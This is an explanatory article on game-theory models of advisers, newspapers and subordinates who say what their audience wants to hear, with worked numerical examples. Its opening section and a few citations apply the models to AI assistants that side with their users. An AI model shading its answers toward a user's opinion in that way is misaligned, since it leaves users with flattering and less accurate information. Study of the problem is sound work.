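# Experts who say what the audience wants to hear: game-theory models of conforming messages

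## How does game theory model an expert who says what the audience wants to hear?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it to study advice, where one person knows something and chooses what to tell another person, who has to act. Some of this work is about experts who shade their advice toward the listener's opinion. The standard examples are financial advisers, newspapers and subordinates reporting to a boss, and some economists now apply this work to AI assistants that side with their users.

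A client owns shares in a company and is fairly sure that they will rise. He asks an adviser, who has studied the accounts and found evidence that the shares will fall. She can tell him so or agree with him.

The adviser is the *sender* and the client is the *audience* (many papers call him the receiver). The *state* is what will actually happen to the shares, R if they rise and L if they lose value. The client's *prior* is the probability he gives each state before she speaks, 0.7 for R and 0.3 for L. The adviser's *signal* is what she found in the accounts, which is evidence that may mislead. Her *message* is what she tells him, and it need not match her signal. She also has a *type*, a lasting trait that she knows and he does not, such as how good her research is or whether she earns a commission. Usage varies, and Sobel's survey of the field, *Signaling Games* (2007), uses "type" for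 anything the sender privately knows, including the state, and "signal" for what she sends.

### Beliefs and equilibrium

Suppose the adviser's research is right 80% of the time, whichever way the shares are going to move. In 100 cases like this one, the shares lose value in 30, and her research correctly points to a fall in 24 of those. The shares rise in the other 70, and her research wrongly points to a fall in 14 of those. Her research therefore points to a fall in 38 cases and is right in 24 of them, so the probability of L after such a signal is 24/38, or about 63%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the evidence in that state, then divides by the total.

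Only the adviser can do this calculation, because the client hears her message but never sees her signal. To learn from the message, he needs a belief about what she would have said if her signal had been different. If he trusts her to report whatever she finds, hearing "fall" raises his probability of L to 63%. If he thinks she says "rise" no matter what, hearing "rise" leaves his probability of R at 70%, where it started.

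His reading of the message therefore depends on her habits, and her habits depend on how he will read the message. An equilibrium is a pair of habits and readings that fit each other. The version in general use is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, for which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, gives three conditions:

1. Each message the sender uses is the best one for her, given how the audience will respond.
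2. The audience's response to each message is the best one for him, given what he then believes.
3. His beliefs follow from Bayes' rule after every message that the sender sometimes sends in equilibrium.

The third condition does not settle what the client should believe after a message that no adviser was expected to send. Suppose every adviser says "rise" whatever she has found, and then one of them says "fall". Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the definition allows the client to conclude either that she has exceptionally strong evidence or that she is incompetent. If he would conclude that she is incompetent, and advisers care what he thinks of them, they all keep saying "rise" and his belief is never tested. Sobel traces the large number of equilibria in signalling games to this freedom in choosing beliefs. Theorists narrow it with extra rules, such as that the audience should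 never attribute a surprising message to a sender who could not possibly gain from it. They can also assume that a few senders are *behavioural types*, who follow a fixed rule such as always telling the truth, so that some messages are no longer surprising.

Equilibria differ in how much the audience learns. In a *separating* equilibrium, senders who know different things send different messages, so the audience can infer what the sender knows. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all the strategic senders (those who choose whichever message benefits them most) send the same message, which reveals nothing about them. In a *babbling* equilibrium, messages may vary, but they are unrelated to what the sender knows, and the audience ignores them. In many other equilibria, the audience learns only part of what the sender knows.

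### Cheap talk and costly signals

Whether senders separate depends a good deal on how costly their messages are. The classic costly signal is education, in Michael Spence's model of the job market. Suppose employers pay 100 to workers they believe to be able and 60 to the rest, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 30 in pay for an able worker and 50 for a less able one. A degree raises pay by 40, so the able worker gets one and the less able worker doesn't. The degree separates them even if it teaches nothing, because it takes the less able worker more effort.

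If the workers say "I am able" instead of earning a degree, both can say it just as easily, so both do, and the employer pays them the same wage. This is *cheap talk*: messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and can't be verified, so they matter only through what the audience infers. Sobel concludes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when sender and audience want exactly the same thing, because a sender whose audience ignores her has no reason to send informative messages. Sobel also concludes that, ties aside, cheap talk cannot change what the audience does if every sender, whatever she knows, ranks the audience's possible actions in the same order.

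Most real advice falls between these cases. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, assumes that bigger lies cost the sender more. This cost could represent the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria he studies, nearly every sender overstates, and the audience knows this and discounts what it hears. If a sender told the literal truth, the audience would discount that too and rate her lower than she deserves.

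### Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser

Cheap talk can still inform when the two sides want roughly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information it can convey. In the usual textbook version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose it is the share of his savings that the client ought to put into stocks. He wants to invest exactly that share, while the adviser wants him to invest that share plus a bias *b*, here set to 0.1. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the share the client invests and the share that person wanted him to invest.

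Exact honesty is not an equilibrium. If the client took the adviser's figure at face value, she would add 0.1 to it, and if he learned to subtract 0.1, she would add more. But a vaguer message can be truthful in equilibrium. Suppose she says only "low" when the right share is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. He then invests the middle of the range she indicates, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right share is exactly 0.3, she wants him to invest 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so either word suits her equally. Below 0.3 she prefers "low" and above it "high", so she has no reason to lie. A split at 0.5 would not work, because he would invest 0.25 or 0.75, and an adviser who knew that the right share was 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and would say "high".

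A third word is impossible with this bias. Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the arithmetic: each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. Two ranges of length 0.3 and 0.7 fit. Three ranges would have to add up to at least 1.2, and there is only 1 to divide. With a bias of 0.01 the adviser can use seven words, and from 0.25 upward nothing but babbling is left. (The theorem behind this has stood, though Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it.)

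The formulas in *Truthful AI Advisors* also show that the vagueness hurts the adviser as well as the client. The client's average squared error is 0.083 if he learns nothing and 0.031 with the two words. The adviser's average loss is always his plus *b*², so about 0.041 with the two words. If she could commit in advance to reporting the exact truth, her loss would be 0.01, but a cheap-talk sender has no way to give up the freedom to shade the truth. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) departs from cheap talk by having the company commit to a reporting policy.

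Crawford and Sobel's adviser, however, wants the client to put more money in stocks and would push him that way even if he started out hostile to them. A sender who flatters the audience by moving toward its opinion needs a different motive.

### What "wants to hear" can mean

The client with the shares both expects a rise and hopes for one, but beliefs and hopes can differ. Suppose a patient is 70% sure that a lump is malignant and hopes that it is not. A doctor who wants to match the patient's belief will say "malignant", while one who wants to match the patient's hope will say "benign". If the doctor wants to look like a good diagnostician, her choice depends on how the patient tells good diagnosticians from bad ones.

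Economists have modelled all three. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, model readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed and newspapers that slant stories to match. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, studies senders who expect the audience to trust good news over bad by more than Bayes' rule justifies. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional Advice*, study the wish to look good, using advisers who care about their reputation for being well informed rather than about the decisions that follow.

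Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, sort explanations for why news outlets echo their readers' opinions into three groups. The first is delegation. A reader who leans toward R and gets only a one-word verdict may sensibly prefer a newspaper that endorses L only when the evidence for it is strong, because he would decide the same way if he saw all the evidence. This gives him no reason to want a false report. The second is psychological. Readers enjoy agreement, and some will give up accuracy for it. The third is reputation, where the reader wants only accuracy but the outlet distorts its reports to seem accurate to him.

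### Approval and reputation

The psychological and reputational explanations imply different payoffs for the sender, and many of these models' results depend on which payoff the modeller assumes.

An *approval payoff* is a reward for the message itself. A client who likes hearing "rise" may tip, renew the contract or click a button even when he knows that the adviser says "rise" to everybody. With the numbers above, an adviser who always says "rise" is right in 70 cases out of 100, compared with 80 for an honest one. In the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, readers know the slant of each outlet, and those who enjoy confirmation enough choose a slanted one anyway. Strictly speaking, this is not cheap talk, since the adviser's payoff depends directly on her words. But it does not work like Spence's degree either, because if "rise" earns the same tip whatever the adviser has found, the tip gives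 her no reason to vary her message with what she knows.

A *reputation payoff* rises with the audience's belief that the sender is skilled, honest or unbiased. How saying "rise" affects the adviser's reputation depends on which advisers the client expects to say it. If he expects all of them to say it, it does nothing for her. The effect also depends on whether he later learns what the shares did, which modellers call *verification*. Verification does not by itself make experts honest. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), the audience judges the expert on both her report and the realized state, but she typically still does not want to reveal her signal truthfully.

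Experts may also behave quite differently depending on what kind of reputation they want. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) distinguishes models in which experts want to seem well informed from models in which they want to seem unbiased or honest. The same paper objects to treating the audience's belief about the expert as the payoff itself. Reputation usually has value because it affects a later choice, such as whom to hire or which newspaper to follow, and an audience that finds two experts equally credible has some freedom to choose which one to reward.

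### A worked example: R and L

One set of numbers is enough to compare these assumptions. The audience gives state R a probability of 0.7 and state L a probability of 0.3, as the client did. Half the experts know the state for certain, and the other half have a signal that is right 80% of the time. Each expert knows which kind she is, but the audience does not.

| Expert | What she has seen | Share of all cases | Her own probability for R |
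|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the state | R | 35% | 100% |
| Knows the state | L | 15% | 0% |
| Has the 80% signal | points to R | 31% | 90% |
| Has the 80% signal | points to L | 19% | 37% |

Even the less informed expert thinks L is more likely when her signal points to L. So any expert who sees L but says R is moving away from her own best assessment and toward the audience's opinion, which is what *conformity* means in these models. Whether saying R after seeing L counts as conformity depends on the prior. If the audience and the expert had both started at 90% for R, the less informed expert would still put R at 69% after a signal for L, and agreeing with the audience would be her honest best guess.

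If every expert reports the state she thinks likelier, the audience hears L in 34% of cases. Reports are correct 90% of the time overall. The audience puts the probability of R at 95% after hearing R and the probability of L at 79% after hearing L, so an honest L reverses its opinion. If every expert says R instead, the audience still puts R at 70% and doesn't find out when an expert had grounds to contradict it, which happens in 34% of cases.

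## What can an audience learn if every expert seeks approval and none is always honest?

Suppose the client with the shares tips his adviser 10 whenever she says R and nothing when she says L, and that she cares only about the tip. Every strategic expert then says R, and the client's probability for R stays at 0.7. If he tipped for L instead, he would always hear L and learn just as little. Honest advice is possible only if the tip is the same for both words, because she then has no reason to prefer either. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) makes the same point about advertising and subscription fees, which have no effect on the equilibrium as long as they do not vary with the message.

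Most advisers also care somewhat about what the client does. Suppose a correct decision by the client is worth 100 to the adviser. An expert who knows the state is L loses 100 by saying R, so a tip of less than 100 will not make her lie. An expert with the 80% signal who sees L is only 63% sure of it, so the client will decide correctly with probability 63% if she says L and 37% if she says R. Honesty is therefore worth only about 26 to her. With a tip of 50, there is an equilibrium in which the fully informed experts report the truth and the less informed ones always say R. The client hears L in 15% of cases, and it is always correct, while R is correct 82% of the time. He decides correctly in 85% of cases, compared with 90% if nobody tipped and every expert was honest.

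A client who wants only information should therefore not pay for the advice. He might pay anyway because he enjoys agreement, as the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model do. One reader among thousands also loses almost nothing by rewarding agreement, since his click barely affects what the columnist writes. Loury (1994), in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, gives a more political reason. Communities use what their members say to judge whether they share the community's values, and for that purpose the approved answer can be worth rewarding even if it provides no useful information about the subject.

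### Reputation without verification

In this version of the example, there is no tip and every expert has a reputation payoff. Skilled experts are those who know the state. The audience initially gives each expert a 50% chance of being skilled, and each expert wants to raise that probability as much as possible. Nobody ever finds out what the shares did.

Every expert saying R is an equilibrium if the audience would take an unexpected L as a sign of low skill. If saying R leaves the audience's estimate of the chance that an expert is skilled at 50%, and saying L would lower it to 20%, even an expert who is certain that L is true does better to say R.

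"Everyone says L" is an equilibrium for the same reason. Every expert says L to a client who is 70% sure of R. The client ignores them all, and he would think less of an expert who agreed with him by saying R.

There are also informative equilibria. Suppose the skilled report the truth, and so say R 70% of the time, and the others say R just as often. Neither word is then more typical of the skilled, so the audience still gives an expert a 50% chance of being skilled whichever word she says, and no expert has a reason to change what she does. The others could pick their words at random or mostly follow their signals. Their signals point to R only 62% of the time, so if they mostly followed them, they would also have to say R after about a fifth of their L signals.

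| What the experts do | Chance of skill after R | Chance of skill after L | Audience's probability for R after hearing R | Audience's probability for L after hearing L | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says R | 50% | Anything below 50% | 70% | Not settled by Bayes' rule | 70% |
| Everyone says L | Anything below 50% | 50% | Not settled by Bayes' rule | 30% | 70% |
| Skilled truthful, others say R 70% of the time at random | 50% | 50% | 85% | 65% | 79% |
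| Skilled truthful, others mostly follow their signals | 50% | 50% | 92% | 82% | 89% |

Complete honesty is not an equilibrium. If the less informed experts reported what they saw, they would say R less often than the skilled experts do. The audience would then put the chance that an expert is skilled at 53% after R and 44% after L, so every expert would want to say R.

In every equilibrium of this game, each expert ends up with a reputation of 50%. If one of the words in use led to a better reputation than the others, every expert would switch to it, so all the words in use must lead to the same reputation. That reputation must be 50%, because the audience's estimates have to average out to the 50% it started with. The experts therefore do equally well in every equilibrium, although the audience does better in some than in others.

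The usual rules for narrowing down equilibria do not help either. Suppose that everyone says R and one expert says L. Under the *intuitive criterion*, the audience should not attribute a surprise to a type of expert who could not gain from it. This excludes nobody, because every type would gain from a good reading of L and lose from a bad one. Under a stricter rule, D1, the audience attributes the surprise to the type that would gain under the widest range of readings, but here that range is the same for every type. The expert could add "I say this because I am skilled", but the unskilled would like the audience to believe that too. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, explain that a rule designed for such announcements has almost no effect when all senders want the same thing. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and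 Burned Money*, also found D1 relatively ineffective in Crawford and Sobel's setting, even when the sender can burn money to make a point, though a stronger version of D1 did narrow the results.

The predictions depend almost entirely on which equilibrium the modeller picks. If everyone says R, experts conform against their own best assessment in 34% of all cases. In the last row of the table, they do so in only 4%. If everyone says L, they contradict both the audience and their own evidence in 66% of cases. Unless the model specifies how the audience interprets each word, a modeller can't predict from a reputation payoff whether experts will conform or in which direction.

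An audience can learn from experts' messages if it can count on how some experts will behave. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, some newspapers always report the truth, and in Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), some advisers always want the same decision. The audience can also learn if experts are actually worse off when they say or do something they would rather not.

### Bernheim's model of conformity

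Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, takes the second route. People in this model have different private inclinations and dislike departing from them. They also want status, which depends on what others infer about their inclinations, not on their actions themselves. Since nobody can observe inclinations directly, people infer them from actions.

Patel and Cartwright (2009), in *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs*, work through a simple case. Each worker has a private ideal number of hours to work per day, anywhere from 0 to 20 with equal probability. Colleagues see his hours but not his ideal. They most admire someone whose ideal is 10, and think less of people who seem lazy or who seem to neglect their families for work. A worker with ideal *t* who works *h* hours, and whom colleagues believe to have ideal *b*, gets

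−(*h* − *t*)² − *E*(10 − *b*)²

where *E* is the weight he puts on esteem. If colleagues are unsure about *b*, the second term is an average over the possibilities.

With *E* at 0.25, everyone whose ideal is not 10 works hours closer to 10 than his ideal, but people with different ideals still work different hours. Someone with an ideal of 5 works 6.5 hours, and his colleagues correctly infer that his ideal is 5. If he worked only 5 hours, they would think his ideal was lower than it is. With *E* at 1.25, everyone with an ideal between 2 and 20 works 10.5 hours, and only those with ideals below 2 work different hours.

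The change comes just above 0.25, and a little algebra shows why. A worker whose ideal is a small number of hours, *s*, below 10 might work *ks* hours short of 10, where *k* is a fraction. He is then working (1 − *k*)*s* hours more than he would like. To pass for someone whose ideal is slightly closer to 10, he has to work longer by *k* times the difference between their ideals. The extra discomfort is proportional to *k*(1 − *k*) and the extra esteem to *E*, and workers stay distinguishable only if the two are equal. Since *k*(1 − *k*) is never more than 1/4, a larger *E* means that imitating a more admired neighbour always brings more esteem than discomfort, and workers with ideals around the middle all end up working the same number of hours. Bernheim concludes that, in general, many people conform to one rigid standard when status matters enough compared with private preferences, and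 nobody does when it matters little.

Esteem in this model declines smoothly as a person's inferred ideal moves away from 10, yet a small departure from the norm can greatly reduce it. Consider a worker whose ideal is 9 hours when everyone around him works 10.5. If he conforms, he loses 2.25 in discomfort and about 35 in esteem, because colleagues know only that his ideal is somewhere between 2 and 20. If he worked 9 hours and colleagues concluded that his ideal was 2, he would lose 80. Nobody works 9 hours in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule again does not determine what colleagues should conclude. If they concluded that his ideal was 9, he would lose only 1.25 and would abandon the norm.

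Patel and Cartwright think people often take behaviour at face value. They cite psychological research on the tendency to attribute other people's actions to their character and overlook social pressure. They also show that naive observers of this kind make conformity less likely and narrow the range of possible norms.

That range is still wide. The norm in the example is 10.5, although colleagues most admire an ideal of 10, and other nearby norms would work too. If the norm were exactly 10, a few workers at both ends would stay out. Patel and Cartwright consider this a weakness of signalling models, but also suggest that real norms may be just as arbitrary. The model also assumes which type people admire, so a modeller can predict which way people will shift their behaviour only if they already know what the audience respects.

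If the action is a stated opinion instead of a working day, people with quite different views all state the same accepted opinion, and some of those whose views are furthest from it say what they think. A listener who hears the accepted opinion learns only that the speaker is not one of these extremists.

### Loury on self-censorship

Loury's essay applies similar reasoning to public debate, without a formal model. It assumes that the people who hold a community's values most sincerely are generally also those who most want to stay in good standing with it. It also assumes everyone knows that the community shuns people who offend against those values. Sincere members therefore have more to lose by saying something offensive and tend to keep quiet, so someone who does say it is less likely to hold the values sincerely than a person about whom listeners know nothing.

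Suppose 100 members of a community doubt that a policy works, and 90 of them share the community's values. Each of the 100 would gain 5 points from speaking out, but being shunned would lose each of the 90 20 points and each of the other ten only 2. So only the ten speak. Listeners correctly conclude that anyone who voices the doubt does not share their values, which gives them a reason to keep shunning doubters. If the community did not already shun doubters, all 100 would speak, 90% of them would share its values, and listeners would have much less reason to start shunning them.

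This makes the convention more stable than "everyone says R" in the reputation game, where the audience's low opinion of an expert who says L is never tested because no expert says it. In Loury's account, listeners regularly meet dissenters and judge them correctly, but the sincere doubters still stay silent.

One of Loury's examples is the American campaign of the 1980s for trade sanctions against South Africa and for universities to sell their shares in companies operating there. Some opponents of apartheid thought sanctions would do more harm than good to black South Africans. But the South African government was the most visible proponent of that argument, so a university president who made it risked sounding like an apologist. Loury writes that few administrators openly argued against selling the shares.

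The essay's most detailed case fits the theory less well. Philipp Jenninger, president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 after a speech that bluntly described how ordinary Germans had admired Hitler in the 1930s. Everyone agreed that Jenninger had long been a fierce opponent of Nazism, so the audience could hardly have mistaken the speaker's values. Loury concedes this in a note and suggests that some listeners wanted to punish anyone who sounded like a sympathizer so that real neo-Nazis would not feel free to speak. Those listeners would be punishing the words themselves, which is closer to an approval payoff than to a reputation payoff.

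Self-censorship can also make a debate look more divided than it is. On some issues, Loury argues, moderates stay silent for fear of being taken for zealots, which leaves the zealots to do most of the talking. Where all the pressure is in one direction, self-censorship produces false agreement. Loury notes in a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, that an apparent consensus can then stop being evidence of anything.

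### How a biased expert can still be credible

An audience can get credible information even when no expert is always honest. Suppose a salesperson wants a customer to buy something but does not care what. If she has one product, her praise for it is uninformative, because she would praise it even if it were bad. If she has two, the customer can ask her which is better. Recommending one means talking down the other, and since she earns the same on both, she has no reason to lie.

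Chakraborty and Harbaugh give an example with two products. The quality of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value to the customer of buying neither. Without advice, the customer expects a quality of 1/2 from either product and buys with probability 1/2. Once the expert tells him which is better, he expects 2/3 from that one and buys with probability 2/3, so both of them gain.

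This works even when the expert favours one item, provided that the audience knows how strong her preference is. In another of their examples, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gains from making either look worse, but four times as much from the first. Viewers should therefore be sceptical when it plays up the first scandal. In equilibrium, they raise their estimate of that scandal only from 0.50 to 0.56 and lower the other to 0.26. If the network plays up the second scandal, they raise that estimate to 0.74 and lower the first to 0.44. Both messages are worth the same to the network because the first scandal counts four times as much.

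The general proof is geometric. A line through the middle of the square of possible states divides it in two, and the expert says only which side the truth is on. Rotating the line by half a circle swaps the two sides, so if she preferred one message at the start, she prefers the other at the end. At some angle in between she must be indifferent, and there she can report truthfully. The expert doesn't have to be fair for this argument to work, but there must be at least two things to compare, and her preferences must not depend on the truth.

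An expert does not always gain from making informative comparisons. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that a candidate benefits from being informative about her plans if she needs only one of two groups of voters, because she can win one group by alienating the other. If she needs both, she is better off saying nothing informative. Comparisons also stop being useful if the audience rewards a particular answer. A novelist can learn which of two chapters is better from an editor who only wants him to think well of the book, but not if he rewards her for preferring the first.

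Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders who care only about what the audience does, not about the state. They show that in equilibrium every message such a sender uses must give her the same payoff, as R and L do in the reputation game. She can often equalize the payoffs by reducing the reliability of the message she most wants the audience to believe.

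In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, with equal odds of either being the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and nothing if he passes neither. He passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure that it is good. If he believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad. The lawmaker is then exactly 75% sure after hearing "reform 2", and can pass it half the time. If he does, either recommendation gives the think tank an average payoff of 1, so it has no reason to deviate. Staying silent would have given it nothing. The lawmaker can fully trust a recommendation of reform 1. The last row of the table above works the same way. The less informed experts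 say R a little too often, which weakens R as a sign of skill until it is no better than L.

All these equilibria depend on exact indifference. As *Robust Communication* (2025) points out, a sender who is indifferent between all her messages has no incentive to be honest. In the think-tank example, the think tank's average payoff in equilibrium can be anything from 0 to 1. Steg and colleagues let the payoffs depend very slightly on which reform is the good one, and found that only equilibria with an average payoff of 0 or 1 can survive. The equilibrium at 1, the informative one described above, survives some of these small changes but not all.

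Uncertainty about the expert's motives may be a bigger problem. Steg and colleagues cite a proof that no informative equilibrium of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's kind exists if the audience is even slightly unsure of the expert's preferences. For example, a salesperson who earns slightly more on one product will recommend it whatever its quality if the customer cannot tell which product that is. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had shown that an informative equilibrium still exists in a narrower case, where the expert has one of a finite number of possible preferences and knows about more items than there are possible preferences.

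## Why do experts lean toward the audience's opinion when the audience wants accuracy?

An employer who wants accurate advice has to reward it. If he later learns the truth, he can pay for accuracy directly. But often he never learns it, because the firm drops the project or too many other things affect the outcome. He can then compare the advice only with his own opinion, so advice that agrees with him looks most accurate.

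*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models this problem without assuming that managers enjoy agreement. The firm wants a worker to put effort into her research but can't observe the effort. As *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes the model, the firm rewards her when her report is close enough to the manager's own estimate. This encourages research up to a point. She and the manager are estimating the same thing, so careful work tends to bring her figure closer to his. But she can also get closer by finding out what he thinks.

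### A worked example of a yes man

Suppose a worker reports to a manager on how much more or less a project is worth than a typical one, in millions. This difference has an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. The manager's view and the worker's evidence each equal the truth plus an error with variance 1. The errors are independent and normally distributed. The worker is paid more the closer her report is to the manager's view.

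If the expert has no idea what the manager thinks, her best estimate is half of what her evidence indicates, because the evidence and the record of typical projects are equally reliable. Her best guess of his view is the same number, since his view is the truth plus an error she can't predict. She therefore does best by reporting her estimate honestly, and the manager can double it to recover her evidence exactly.

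Now suppose she gets a hint, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. The hint is his view plus another error with variance 1. As evidence about the project, it is half as reliable as her own research, because it contains both his error and hers in reading him. Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The precisions are 1 for the record of typical projects, 1 for her research and 0.5 for the hint, or 2.5 in total, so

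honest estimate = 0.4 × her evidence + 0.2 × the hint

To guess his view, she also has to guess his error. The hint differs from her honest estimate partly because of his error and partly because of her misreading. These two errors have the same variance, so she should put half of the difference down to his. The report that pays best is therefore halfway between her honest estimate and the hint:

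best-paid report = 0.2 × her evidence + 0.6 × the hint

If her evidence puts the project 2 million below average and the hint puts it 1 million above, her honest estimate is 0.6 million below. The report that pays her most is 0.2 million above, so she recommends a project she believes is worse than average.

| What the worker has and does | Average squared distance from the truth | Average squared distance from the manager's view |
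|---|---|---|
| Nothing, reports the average | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Evidence only, honest | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Evidence and hint, honest | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Evidence and hint, best-paid report | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Hint only, best-paid report | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A hint about the manager's view also gives the worker less reason to do research. Research reduces her distance from his view from 2.00 to 1.50 without the hint, but only from 0.67 to 0.60 with it. A worker who has the hint but does no research earns more than an honest worker who has the hint and does the research. If the manager announced his view, she could match it exactly and her research would earn her nothing.

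Even if the manager knows all this, he can only partly correct for it. He can subtract the influence of his own view from her report, but he doesn't know how she misread that view, and her report gives that error three times the weight of her evidence. If he uses all his information as well as possible, the average squared error of his final estimate is 0.50 without a worker and 0.33 with a worker who has no hint. With a worker who has a hint and sends the report that pays her most, it is 0.48, so her report barely improves his estimate.

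### Weaker incentives, or better contracts

A flat wage would remove her reason to distort the report, but it would also remove her reason to do the research. Prendergast concludes that firms may still do best without incentive contracts, to keep their workers honest. In the example, a smaller bonus would not be enough, because a worker who cares only about money sends the same report for a small bonus as for a large one. If she also dislikes being wrong, a smaller bonus keeps her report closer to her honest estimate.

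Prendergast also expects decisions to be more centralised when workers want to conform. The example suggests one reason. When the worker has no hint, the manager gives her evidence and his own view a weight of one third each in his final estimate. When she is a yes man, he gives his own view a weight of 48% and her evidence 5%. He then has good reason to decide mostly by himself, even though she knows as much about the project as he does.

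Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get both effort and honesty, so firms don't have to choose between them. In the example, the manager could ask for two numbers, her evidence and her hint, and do the yes man's calculation for her. He would pay her according to how close 0.2 times the first plus 0.6 times the second came to his view. She could then do no better than report both numbers truthfully, and he would learn her evidence exactly.

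Under this simple contract, though, many false pairs of numbers would pay her just as well as the true pair, so she is honest only because she is indifferent, as in the equilibria of Chakraborty and Harbaugh. The contract still rewards her for studying the manager instead of the project. To write it, the manager also has to know that she has a hint and how reliable it is, and a firm seldom knows this about office gossip.

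### Should the manager hide his opinion?

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, concludes from Prendergast's model that if hints cause the problem, the manager should keep his opinion to himself until the report is in. It adds that a firm that compares workers' reports should also stop the workers from talking to one another. But the post objects that real bosses of yes men usually make their opinions plain.

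The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who also judge by comparing opinions. A manager whose subordinates all disagree with him looks incompetent to his superiors, so he wants his subordinates to know what to say. This is plausible, but the post offers no evidence. It also changes the problem, since a manager in this position no longer wants accuracy from his staff.

Another reason to share opinions is that they can be useful. De Bettignies and Zabojnik study a worker who is rewarded only if the project goes ahead, which requires the firm's final estimate to be close to the true value. Her reward does not depend on agreeing with the manager. Knowing what the manager knows helps her decide where to look and keeps her from finding out the same things again. But it also gives her less reason to try hard, because the final estimate will be fairly good even if she doesn't.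 If his information saves her only a little work, he does better to hide it.

But managers can hide too much. A worker who knows that managers sometimes hide information will suspect that a manager who claims to know nothing is doing so, and will make less effort even when the manager really knows nothing. De Bettignies and Zabojnik show that a manager who could commit to a policy in advance would share his information more often than one who decides case by case. They mention opening the firm's books to all employees as a practical way to commit. In their model, managers with more precise information share it less, because workers rely on it more.

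### Judging experts on outcomes

The manager in Prendergast's model never finds out what the project was worth, but investors see what happened to a share and can judge an analyst by comparing her report with the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen examined whether such comparisons make experts honest. The experts in their main model do not know how good they are.

In the R and L example, an expert no longer knows whether she is one of the half who are always right or one of the half who are right 80% of the time, so she thinks each of her signals has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose everyone reports honestly and the client later sees what the shares did. He raises the probability that she is skilled from 50% to 56% if her report was right, and lowers it to 0 if it was wrong, since skilled experts are never wrong. She therefore wants to be right. After a signal for L she is 79% sure of L,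 so she says L, and honesty is an equilibrium.

Every message in use had to lead to the same reputation when the audience could not verify the outcome. When the audience can verify it, the reputation each message earns depends on an uncertain outcome, so experts with different evidence prefer different messages.

But experts report honestly only if the client's opinion is not too strong. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, with two states and two signals, his prior for R must be no further from 50% than the experts' average accuracy is, so here it must be between 10% and 90%. If he were 95% sure of R, an expert who saw L would still think R more likely, by 68% to 32%, and would say R to protect her reputation. She would not strictly be conforming, since R is her best guess. The client would still lose information, because an honest report of her evidence would have raised his probability for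 L from 5% to 32%.

Other equilibria exist within the range where honesty is possible. In one, all experts say R. In another, with a prior of 70%, experts who see L say so only two thirds of the time. Because some of those who say R have seen L, a wrong R leaves an expert with a reputation of 42% instead of 0. This makes R safer to say, and experts who see L are indifferent between agreeing with the client and contradicting him.

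The effect of a strong prior is more serious when several experts speak in turn. Suppose the client starts at 70%, and the first expert honestly says R. Everyone's probability for R rises to 95%, which is outside the range in which experts report honestly, so every later expert says R whatever she has found. In about 5% of these cases the first expert was wrong, and no later expert will correct her. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice*, where evidence varies continuously in strength, experts who speak in sequence also stop being informative after a finite number of reports, before anyone has learned the state for certain.

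David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein started this line of research in 1990 with a model of two experts who speak one after the other. They found that the second expert could not report honestly, which they attributed mainly to skilled experts' tendency to receive similar signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that honest reporting also fails when the experts' signals are independent given the state.

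### Why exact honesty fails

The honest equilibrium in the R and L example depends on having only two possible signals. An expert who sees L can say only L or R, and these differ enough that she prefers the truth. If she could shade her report slightly toward the audience's opinion, she usually would.

Suppose everybody expects the economy to grow by 2%, but a forecaster's own evidence indicates 6%. If she considers the evidence and the general opinion equally reliable, she expects 4%. Suppose also that the audience takes whatever figure she gives as her evidence, and later judges her skill by how close it was to actual growth. She should then claim that her evidence indicated 4%, because that is the growth she expects. If the audience learned to double the distance between her figure and 2%, she would say 3%, which it would interpret as 4%. No exact figure can be honest in equilibrium, much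 as in Crawford and Sobel's model, although this forecaster has no stake in what anyone decides.

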